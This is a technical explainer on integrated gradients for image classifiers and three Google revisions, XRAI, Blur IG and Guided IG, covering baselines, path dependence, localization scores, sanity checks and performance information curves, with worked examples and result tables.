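# XRAI, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients: three revisions of integrated gradients for images

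## Integrated gradients on images, and why its maps look noisy

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as the label an image classifier gives a photograph. It divides the network's score for that label among the pixels, showing which parts of the picture raised the score and which lowered it. Three researchers at Google published the method in 2017, and others have since applied it to retinal photographs and electrocardiograms. On everyday photographs its output often looks wrong, with credit scattered over the background and little or none given to dark objects. Google researchers later published three revisions for images: XRAI in 2019, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) in 2020 and Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) in 2021. All three keep the core of the original method, which is to add up gradients along a path from an uninformative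 image to the real one.

### How the method shares out a score

An attribution is the signed share of a model's output score that a method assigns to one input feature, here usually a pixel. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions were positive on the rims of the lesions and negative inside them, and they concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries.

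A saliency map is an image that shows the attributions of all pixels or regions, usually as brightness. The way it is drawn can hide information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) adds up the attributions of a pixel's colour channels, takes the absolute value and caps the most extreme one percent. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a bright pixel may have counted against the label.

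IG measures how much each pixel contributed by comparing the image with a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's score is close to zero, and they used an all-black image for object recognition.

The simplest way to measure a pixel's influence would be the gradient at the photograph itself, meaning the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. This fails when the score has levelled off. Take a model with one input that rises in step with the input from 0 to 1 and stays flat at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. IG avoids the problem by measuring the gradient at every point on the straight line between baseline and input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution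 of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the images along the way are copies of the same photograph at rising brightness. The integral is the average gradient for feature i over all these copies, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole output.

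A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m short steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Each step requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the exact value. They check the sum against a property they call completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. If the computed attributions miss that total by a wide margin, the sum needs more steps.

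### Why the route matters

Nothing in completeness requires a straight line. A path method is any attribution method that adds up gradients along a route from a baseline to the input. Let t run from 0 at the start of the route to 1 at its end. Feature i then receives

$$\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,v_i(t)\,dt ,$$

where g_i(t) is the gradient of F for feature i at the image that the route has reached at t, and v_i(t) is the rate at which the feature's value is changing there.

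Over any very short stretch of the route, the change in the score equals the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times its movement. The method credits each feature with its own term. Adding the terms along the whole route gives the full change in score, which depends only on the route's endpoints, though each feature's share of it depends on the route taken between them.

The attributions depend on the path taken from the baseline to the input. Suppose a model with two features computes F = x₁x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), so that the attributions sum to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. On the straight line, both gradients rise evenly from 0 to 1, so each feature receives 0.5. If the path instead goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), x₁ receives 0 because x₂ is still 0 while x₁ changes. x₂ then receives the full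 1 because x₁ is already 1.

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline can change the result just as much. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the same product and start the straight line at (1, 0). They get 0 and 1, because only x₂ changes along that line. They consider neither split an error, since each answers a different question about the model. The number of steps also affects the result for this product. With 20 steps, the sum gives each feature 0.525, so the total is 5 percent too high. With 200 steps, it is 0.5 percent too high.

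A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions, so a vast number of different maps satisfy it. Pixels also behave much more like the factors of a product than like separate causes. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) observe that a pixel is never influential by itself, because the information in an image is in edges and textures made up of many pixels.

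### Two complaints about photographs

People who use IG on photographs complain first about speckle. Sturmfels and colleagues ran it on Inception V4, an image classifier, using pictures that the network labelled correctly and with high confidence. For a goldfinch, the map highlighted the green background as well as the bird. Summing over too few steps is unlikely to be the cause, since they used 500 and the attributions added up to almost exactly the right total. A correct total rules out a gross error, though individual attributions could still be inaccurate.

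Their plots show that the credit arises mostly early on the line, while the picture is still very dim. The score for the correct class climbs steeply there and barely changes afterwards, and the large gradients occur in the same stretch. The map therefore depends heavily on how the network responds to near-black copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey point out that such images can lie outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

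The other complaint is that integrated gradients gives too little attribution to dark objects when the baseline is black. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline, so a black pixel receives zero attribution however the network uses it. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a photograph of a black beetle, for which the map leaves the centre of the beetle empty and marks bright pixels in the background. Dark pixels that are not fully black also receive less attribution. At the same average gradient, a pixel with an intensity of 0.1 gets a ninth of the attribution of one at 0.9.

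This behaviour is defensible if the baseline represents absence, since a method should not credit what is not there. Sturmfels and colleagues accept this reasoning but show that a fixed value can represent absence badly. They give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a patient's blood sugar of zero would get zero attribution, although that level would be fatal. Black is a similarly poor baseline when the object in the picture is a beetle or a killer whale. Choosing another colour doesn't solve the problem, because the method then ignores pixels of that colour.

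### Three diagnoses from Google

The three revisions are based on different explanations of what goes wrong. For XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues argued that attributions to single pixels are unreliable and that sums over regions are more stable. For Blur IG, Xu and colleagues argued that a path can pass through images containing features that the photograph lacks, so that the map reflects those features. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues argued that the straight-line path crosses regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, and that these gradients are similar from step to step, so they don't cancel out.

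These explanations are compatible, and each leads to a different fix. XRAI keeps the straight path but assigns attribution to regions instead of individual pixels, while Blur IG and Guided IG change the path. The explanation behind Blur IG applies most strongly to a popular fix for the dark-pixel problem, replacing the black baseline with random noise. Xu and colleagues found that, on a photograph of a starfish, IG with a noise baseline marked spurious features away from the animal.

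The teams behind the three methods also overlap. Andrei Kapishnikov, Tolga Bolukbasi, Fernanda Viégas and Michael Terry developed XRAI at Google Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Blur IG was developed by Shawn Xu of Google AI Healthcare, Subhashini Venugopalan of Google Research and Mukund Sundararajan, who had co-written the original IG paper. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and Terry then developed Guided IG with Venugopalan, Besim Avci and Ben Wedin. The public *Saliency Library* (2017) from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group includes code for all three methods and plain IG. Its code last changed in March 2024, and the repository is now archived.

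### Scoring a map against a human outline

Most comparisons of these methods include Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which uses the gradients of a class score at the network's final convolutional layer. Because that layer keeps only a coarse spatial grid, the result is a smooth, low-resolution map of the regions that matter for the class. Grad-CAM uses no baseline or path.

To compare maps with numbers, researchers often use localization scores, which measure how well a saliency map matches an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. Suppose that an image has six pixels, and that the outline covers two of them. A method gives the object pixels 0.9 and 0.4, and the background pixels 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0. Three scores are common:

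- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random object pixel ranks above a random background pixel. There are eight such pairs and the map orders seven correctly, so the AUC is 0.875. A random ranking would average 0.5.
- F1 needs a cut-off. At 0.5 the map selects two pixels, one of them on the object. Half of the selection is right (precision) and it finds half of the object (recall), so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.5.
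- Mean absolute error treats the outline as a map of ones and zeros and averages the differences. Here they are 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an average of about 0.23. Lower is better.

On ImageNet photographs, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.710, an F1 of 0.674 and an error of 0.219 for IG with a black baseline. Grad-CAM did better on all three, at 0.742, 0.715 and 0.194. Part of this gap may come from scoring the maps against an outline of the object. If the object is a bird, the score counts every pixel inside the outline, including plumage that the network may not need, so it favours a broad patch over a few precise marks on the beak and wing.

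A map can score highly without access to the model. In the tests for Guided IG, Kapishnikov and colleagues included an edge detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and does not use the network. On ImageNet it reached an AUC of about 0.61, against 0.63 to 0.67 for IG, depending on the classifier. On Open Images, another photograph collection, the edge detector scored higher than IG, with 0.606 against 0.557. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video models, also reports that a control map marking only the centre of the frame achieved substantial localization scores on 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects. Photographers and camera operators tend to put the subject in the middle, and objects tend to have edges, so a map can match an object's outline without reflecting anything about the classifier.

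A correct map can also fail to match the object's outline, because networks use context. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example in 2017, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which IG also marked pixels on the leaf beneath the insect. If the network relies on leaves to recognise butterflies, those pixels belong on the map, but a localization score penalizes the map for including them. The problem is more serious in medical images. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used set of brain scans in which parts of the image outside the tumour predict its type. A classifier could use those cues, and a map that marked only the tumour would then score well without showing what the classifier had learned.

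## XRAI: ranking image segments instead of pixels

XRAI ranks the segments of a photograph by the average IG attribution of their pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues developed it after finding that IG can assign zero attribution to a pixel that the classification depends on. They showed this on an artificial classifier with two inputs.

### A test with two pixels

Kapishnikov and colleagues considered an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. They laid a 20 by 20 grid over the possible pairs of values, set the score to 1 at (127, 127) and to a random number between 0 and 0.5 at every other grid point, then interpolated between the points to get a smooth surface. A score above 0.5 means a positive classification. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, because moving either one a short way from 127 turns the classification negative.

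A sensible method should therefore give each of them some credit there. Kapishnikov and colleagues stated this as a condition called Perturbation-ε. Let Δy be the amount by which the score falls when feature i goes to zero and all other features stay as they are. For a chosen ε above 0 and no larger than 1, the method must satisfy

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \ge \varepsilon\,\Delta y .$$

If setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0.4, then Δy is 0.6, and an ε of 0.1 requires an attribution of at least 0.06. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines a stricter version of this condition, in which the attribution must equal Δy.

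The plain gradient fails because the surface is flat at its peak. IG fails on some of the random surfaces and passes on others. With a black baseline, its path is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (127, 127), along which both pixels brighten at the same rate. Suppose the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 along this diagonal. If the two gradients are equal all the way, each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5. But the gradient for x₁ depends on the random scores just beside the diagonal. If the surface slopes only in the direction of x₂, then x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, even though the scores on the diagonal are the same.

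Kapishnikov and colleagues object that the credit IG gives a vital pixel depends on the model's behaviour far from the image. In a real network, that behaviour could change with the initial weights or the learning rate, and they think a good method should be unaffected by such changes. This is hard to achieve with IG, which is designed to use gradients far from the image because those close to it can vanish. Their test also uses random surfaces, which may be rougher than anything a trained classifier computes, and they give no failure rate. The test proves that IG can miss a vital pixel, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on photographs.

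### Cutting up the photograph

XRAI begins with two independent computations. One divides the photograph into segments using only its colours, and the other runs IG on the network.

XRAI segments the image with a graph-based algorithm by Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher, which joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger groups. A scale parameter influences how large the segments become, but scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* explains that their size and number can still vary greatly with local contrast. One scale might split a bird into twenty pieces, while another merges it with the branch it sits on.

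Kapishnikov and colleagues run the algorithm six times, with scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1200, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of scale. They discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and pool the rest. Each run's segments cover roughly the whole image, so the pooled segments overlap heavily, with a total area about six times that of the image. For example, a bird's wing may be a segment of its own and also part of larger segments that cover the body or the whole bird.

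XRAI then widens every segment by 5 pixels. Segment boundaries tend to follow edges in the picture, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Widening keeps both sides in the same segment.

### Two baselines in place of one

XRAI runs IG with two baselines, one all black and one all white, and averages the two attribution maps. This is meant to solve the black beetle problem, in which IG with a black baseline gives no attribution to the beetle's black pixels.

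Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A pixel with value x gets its average gradient multiplied by x − 0 when the baseline is black and by x − 1 when it is white. The sizes of these two factors always add up to the same number:

$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1 .$$

A dark pixel with value 0.1 has a factor of size 0.1 with the black baseline and 0.9 with the white one. For a bright pixel with value 0.9, these sizes are swapped. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that every pixel has an equal chance of contributing, whatever its brightness. In the beetle image, using both baselines highlights dark pixels as well as bright ones.

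But the identity leaves out the signs, and x − 1 is negative for every pixel that is not fully white. In a linear model where a pixel has weight w, its attribution is wx from a black baseline and w(x − 1) from a white one, so the average is w(x − 0.5). IG would produce the same result from a mid-grey baseline, which gives a mid-grey pixel zero attribution. In a deep network, the gradients on the path from black differ from those on the path from white, so the two terms seldom cancel exactly. Even so, the equal weights don't guarantee that XRAI treats pixels equally, because it sums signed values.

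Another common remedy is to average IG over several baselines of random noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected this because the map changes from run to run, and because pixels that happen to resemble the noise get less weight than others. Using more baselines is also slower, since each one requires its own run of IG. For Google's commercial service, Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* also suggests using black and white baselines together, for both IG and XRAI.

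### Choosing segments one at a time

XRAI now builds up a selection of pixels, called the mask, which starts out empty. In each round it looks at every remaining segment and considers only the pixels that the mask does not yet contain. It adds up their attributions, keeping the signs, and divides by their number. The segment with the highest result joins the mask. If s is a segment, M the mask and A_i the attribution of pixel i, the quantity to maximize is

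$$\text{gain}(s) = \frac{1}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)}\sum_{i \,\in\, s \setminus M} A_i ,$$

where s∖M stands for the part of s outside M. The rounds continue until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

Suppose there are three segments. A has an area of 100 pixels and a total attribution of 0.40. B contains all of A, and has an area of 300 pixels and a total attribution of 0.60. C lies outside B, and has an area of 50 and a total of 0.10.

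| Segment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 / 100 = 0.004 | already chosen | already chosen |
| B | 0.60 / 300 = 0.002 | 0.20 / 200 = 0.001 | 0.20 / 200 = 0.001 |
| C | 0.10 / 50 = 0.002 | 0.10 / 50 = 0.002 | already chosen |

XRAI selects A first. B and C were tied at that point, but two thirds of B's attribution came from pixels it shares with A. Without those pixels, B's attribution drops to 0.001 per pixel, so C is selected next and the rest of B last. If XRAI didn't divide by area, B would have come first because it has the largest total attribution.

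The printed algorithm uses the formula above, but Kapishnikov and colleagues state in a footnote that they obtained their reported results with a different one, which averages the attributions over the segment and the existing mask together (s∪M). They add that the printed version can produce better results and refer readers to their published code.

Both formulas give the same order in the example, but they can give different orders if the image also has a segment D with an area of 20 and an attribution of 0.01. Once A is in the mask, adding D gives a combined average of 0.41 / 120, or about 0.0034, and adding C gives 0.50 / 150, or about 0.0033. The combined formula therefore picks D before C, although C has four times as much attribution per pixel. This formula favors small segments because adding one barely lowers the mask's average.

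XRAI explains a classification by the order in which it selects image segments. A user can show the top 5 percent of the image, or any other share, to see which parts come first. In a photograph of two goldfinches, XRAI selects one bird within the first 3 percent of the area and both by 10 percent. In a picture of a leopard, it begins with the face, which is enough for the classifier to recognise the animal, and then adds the body.

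XRAI can discard speckle because it keeps the signs of the attributions. In a photograph of a balloon, some background areas contain many pixels with large positive and negative attributions that add up to nearly zero. A map of absolute values would show these areas as bright, but XRAI ranks them low.

XRAI does not require the attributions to come from IG. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) tests other methods by passing their maps through the XRAI steps and comparing the top-ranked regions with outlines on the scans. Google Cloud offers a version of XRAI that uses a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. XRAI was also later run on Guided IG maps.

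### How well the regions match objects

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared XRAI with Grad-CAM and several forms of IG on ImageNet photographs with human annotations. XRAI scored best on all three localization metrics.

| Method | AUC | F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
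| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because XRAI starts from the same black-and-white attributions. Using both baselines instead of black alone had raised IG's AUC of 0.710 by only 0.019. Grouping the pixels into segments raised it by another 0.107, so most of XRAI's advantage on this test comes from the segments. XRAI also did better than every form of IG on the paper's own measures, AIC and SIC, though Grad-CAM came close to XRAI.

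The pictures in the paper suggest why XRAI outlines objects better than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM tends to pick one spot and expand it into a smooth blob, which may lie between the objects if there are two. In a picture of a Sussex spaniel, the blob grew outwards from one eye, while XRAI picked out both eyes and the snout separately.

It is unclear whether the annotations were object outlines or bounding boxes. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the data as a segmentation set, which would mean outlines. Xu and colleagues, who reprinted the same scores for their own comparison, describe the annotations as bounding boxes on 9,684 images. A box includes background in its corners, so if the annotations were boxes, a map that followed the object perfectly would lose points.

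Localization scores favour broad patches, which helps XRAI because its segments follow the edges of objects and every pixel in a newly selected segment gets the same rank. A useful control would have been to rank the same segments without the network, for example by their distance from the centre of the picture. Without that control, we can't tell from the localization table how much of the score the segments would earn alone.

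Later results on skin lesions are consistent with this worry. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 images, using a classifier trained to detect melanoma. Aksoy measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the lesion outline divided by their combined area. Because this value depends on the cut-off applied to the map, Aksoy calculated it at 19 cut-offs and took the area under the resulting curve. A perfect map would score 0.9.

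XRAI came first with 0.184, against 0.061 for plain IG with a black baseline. LIME, which hides segments of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction, came second with 0.141. The two methods that use segments took the top two places, although they measure importance in very different ways. All the scores were low, and XRAI's lead nearly disappeared on small lesions, where it scored 0.106 and Blur IG scored 0.096.

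### Segments that ignore the network

Xu and colleagues, who proposed Blur IG, called the segmentation "oblivious to the model" and argued that XRAI sacrifices some faithfulness to the network for maps that look more coherent. Two classifiers that use entirely different parts of a photograph still get the same segments. If one of them relies on a small patch of an evenly coloured wall, XRAI may have no segment for that patch and can only rank the whole wall.

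On 141 retinal photographs with outlines of diabetic lesions, XRAI had the lowest AUC of six methods, at 0.805. IG with the same two baselines reached 0.818. Grouping the pixels slightly lowered the AUC here, though it had raised the AUC considerably on everyday photographs.

The way XRAI processes segments may be part of the reason. Some signs of the disease are tiny dark or yellowish spots. A segment of 4 by 5 pixels just meets the minimum size, and widening it by 5 pixels on every side can enlarge it to 14 by 15, or 210 pixels. If all the attribution is in the original 20 pixels, the average attribution per pixel falls to about a tenth. The average falls much less for a larger lesion, because the added border is small compared with the lesion's area.

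Google Cloud similarly recommends XRAI for natural photographs with strong contrast and several objects, and IG for X-rays, where low contrast makes segmentation difficult. It also warns against using XRAI on panoramas and very large images.

The choice of segmentation algorithm can affect how faithful an attribution method is. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests faithfulness under controlled conditions, ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms. LIME passed the test at both settings with segments from SAM, a large neural network trained for segmentation, but failed at one setting with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which XRAI uses. Unlike LIME, XRAI can choose among six overlapping divisions of the image, which gives it some protection. However, all six come from the same algorithm, so a boundary not marked by a change in colour may be missing from all of them.

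### Are sums over regions more reliable?

The argument for XRAI is that attributions are more trustworthy for regions than for single pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues first support this with the two-pixel test, where they say the attributions of x₁ and x₂ always add up to 1.0, even when the split between them is arbitrary.

The total is the score at the peak minus the score at the baseline, (0, 0). The baseline score is itself a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the total can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The two pixels are the entire image, and completeness by definition fixes the total for an entire image. It does not fix the total for a region that covers only part of one.

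A region can in fact have the same problem as a pixel. Adding up the IG attributions inside a region R gives

$$\sum_{i \in R} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in R} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

This is what IG would assign to the region if its pixels were a single feature moving from baseline to image. One can therefore repeat the two-pixel test with two halves of a photograph instead of two pixels, and build a model that depends on a half to which IG assigns zero.

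A region's total attribution also doesn't show how the model's output would change without that region. Let a and b go from 0 to 1 as two regions go from black to their normal appearance. Suppose one model computes ab, which requires both regions, and another computes a + b − ab, which requires only one of them. Both models output 0 for the black image and 1 for the full image.

| Model | IG total for each region | Loss of score if one region turns black |
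|---|---|---|
| Needs both regions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs either region | 0.5 | 0 |

The totals are identical, but blacking out one region destroys the first model's score and doesn't change the second's. Ancona and colleagues proved a general result of this kind about a property they called Sensitivity-n, which holds if the attributions of any n features add up to the change in the score when those features are set to zero. When n covers all the features, this is completeness. IG has the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that complete and linear methods, including IG, can wrongly predict how even very simple models would respond to changes in the input.

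So a larger sum does not always mean a more important region, and whether it usually does is an empirical question. The paper's best-known evidence is a photograph of a cat and a dog, with attributions for the label "cat". The gradient is large on both animals, since changing the dog also affects the score for "cat". The IG attributions add up to a positive number inside the box around the cat and a negative number inside the box around the dog, so XRAI can rank the cat first.

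Kapishnikov and colleagues explain the signs of attributions with a thought experiment. Adding a cat to an empty picture raises the score for "cat" from 0 to 1.0. Adding a dog, which competes with the cat for the classifier's confidence, then lowers the score to 0.6. The cat should therefore get +1.0 and the dog −0.4, while a background that doesn't affect the score should get about zero.

These figures depend on adding the cat first. If the dog comes first, the score stays at 0 until the cat appears and raises it to 0.6, so the dog gets 0 and the cat 0.6. IG brightens both animals together. A simple model that fits all of these scores is c(1 − 0.4d), where c and d run from 0 to 1 as the cat and the dog appear. For this model, the straight path gives the cat +0.8 and the dog −0.2. The cat still ranks above the dog, which is all that XRAI needs here. However, this is only one photograph, and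 it is a favourable one because the animals compete for the same output and occupy clearly separate areas.

Broader support for averaging comes from Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. They compared the gradient map of a trained network with that of an ideal network trained on unlimited data. Call the difference at pixel i the error e_i. If one replaces each gradient by the average over its segment, the total squared error falls by

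$$\sum_{S} |S|\,\mathrm{Var}_S(e) ,$$

where |S| is the number of pixels in segment S and Var_S(e) is the variance of the errors inside it. Four pixels with errors of 3, −1, 1 and −3 average out to zero, so the whole error disappears. Four pixels with an error of 2 each have no variance, and averaging does not help at all. Averaging never makes the error larger, and it helps most when neighbouring errors are unrelated.

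Gong and colleagues also tested this on networks trained separately for the same task. Maps averaged over segments were much more similar across networks than pixel maps were. Their own method, which uses one fixed set of segments, was also more stable than XRAI. They think this is because XRAI's regions depend on the attributions, so a small change in the attributions can change which segments it chooses. Their proof assumes fixed segments, so it does not apply to XRAI.

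A map can also be stable without being correct. Averaging over the entire photograph would produce the most stable map, but that map would not show where the evidence lies. Two networks may have learned to use different details, in which case their maps should differ. Gong and colleagues accept that variation between networks matters less to someone debugging a particular one. People often make saliency maps for debugging, and there the stability of regional averages is only a partial argument for using them.

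### Does the map still depend on the model?

If a saliency map looks much the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, it cannot explain what the trained network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that several methods produce such maps, and that IG did not convincingly pass the visual part of their test. Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that IG's attributions do depend on the model, and that XRAI must too because it is built on those attributions.

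For the first half of the argument they cite *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a short response to Adebayo's group. It examines a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline all those pixels get zero attribution from any network. This alone raises the rank correlation between two maps, which measures how similarly they order the pixels. Taking absolute values raises it further. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps from the trained and randomized networks fell to zero.

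With absolute values and only the non-black pixels, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly traced this remaining correlation to the factor (x_i − x′_i), which contains the image and is the same for every network. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image had a correlation of 0.424. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown IG to be trustworthy, only that the earlier test did not show it to be untrustworthy.

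Kapishnikov and colleagues added their own comparison between a digit classifier trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels. With black and white baselines, the IG map followed the digit for the first classifier and was scattered for the second. This test, too, used IG before any grouping into regions.

The second half of the argument is weaker. XRAI does use signed attributions, the form in which Sundararajan and Taly found no correlation. But it combines them with segments that are the same for every network, so even random attributions produce a map made of pieces with the outlines of real objects. The map can depend on the attributions and still change very little when they change. Only a test of XRAI itself can show whether its maps change enough. In a later outside evaluation, XRAI failed a weight-randomization test, which replaces the network's learned weights with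 random ones.

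## Performance information curves: scoring a map by sharpening a blurred image

A performance information curve (PIC) scores a saliency map using a blurred photograph. The test sharpens the parts that the map ranks highest and records how soon the classifier recognises the picture again. Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced PICs in the XRAI paper to complement localization scores. Unlike those scores, the test needs no human outline of the object, and it runs the network on every altered image.

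### From blurred to sharp

The test has six steps:

1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Give the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 5 percent, their original values again. The result is called a bokeh image, after photographs that show a sharp subject against a blurred background.
3. Run the classifier on the bokeh image.
4. Compress the bokeh image and the original without loss, using the WebP format, and divide the first file size by the second. This ratio is the bokeh image's information level.
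5. Repeat this for larger shares of the pixels and for many photographs, and sort all the bokeh images into bins by information level.
6. Average the classifier's performance within each bin, draw the curve across the bins and take the area under it.

The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of bokeh images in each bin that the classifier labels correctly. The softmax information curve (SIC) uses the softmax score, which is the probability the network gives to a label. It plots the median in each bin, as *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes, of the label's score on the bokeh image divided by its score on the original photograph.

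Suppose one bin holds five bokeh images with ratios of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and the classifier gets the first two wrong. The AIC at that point is 0.6 and the SIC is 0.80. If the lowest ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.09 and the classifier still misclassified that image, neither value would change.

The original paper leaves several settings unspecified. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) used a Gaussian blur with a radius of 20 pixels, 25 bokeh images per photograph and 100 bins.

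Earlier tests were designed to find the smallest region that is enough for a correct label. Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted to rank every part of the image by importance. In a picture of a husky on snow, the dog may be enough for the right label, but someone checking the model would also want to know that the snow is the next most important region.

They start from a blurred image because cutting out a region and blanking the rest creates a hard boundary, which can itself affect the classifier. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses blurred starting images in similar tests to reduce the number of outliers. Bokeh images resemble real photographs when the sharp part is one compact region. A speckled map instead produces isolated sharp pixels scattered over a blur, which no camera would record, so starting from a blur makes the test images more realistic mostly for maps made of regions.

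### Why file size and not area

Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected the obvious horizontal axis, the share of pixels restored so far, because they thought it would heavily penalize maps made of connected regions. A few pixels along an object's edges can carry more information about it than the same number from a smooth area. They give the example of a cat, which is easier to recognise from a sketch than from a small patch of its fur. A grainy map can include edge pixels from all over the picture, while a map made of regions must also include their smooth interiors.

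When information is measured by file size, a pixel's contribution depends on its surroundings, because lossless compression predicts pixels from their neighbours. A smooth interior adds little to the file, while an isolated sharp pixel on a blurred background adds a lot. For the same number of restored pixels, a compact region therefore usually has a lower information level than scattered points, which favours XRAI and Grad-CAM over pixel maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues also defend using file size because cluttered images take people more effort to read. That is a reason to prefer tidy maps, but it has no bearing on whether a map is faithful to the network.

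Later results cast doubt on the penalty they feared. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a version of the insertion score that also starts from a blurred photograph but counts restored pixels. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the model's score as pixels are added in order of attribution. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.897, XRAI 0.865 and IG 0.725, so region maps did well without any advantage from file size.

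XRAI did badly in the opposite test, called deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and rewards a fast drop in the score. Its deletion score was 0.346, the worst of 11 existing methods, against 0.197 for IG. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this is because deletion suits maps that mark important places sharply, while a method with more spread-out maps did best on insertion. A PIC only adds pixels, so weakness at deletion doesn't lower a method's PIC score.

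### The first results

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested nine rankings on ImageNet photographs with two classifiers. Two of the rankings, an edge detector and a random order, are controls that don't use either classifier. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient at the photograph by the pixel's value.

| Method | ResNet50-V2 SIC | ResNet50-V2 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
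| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
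| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

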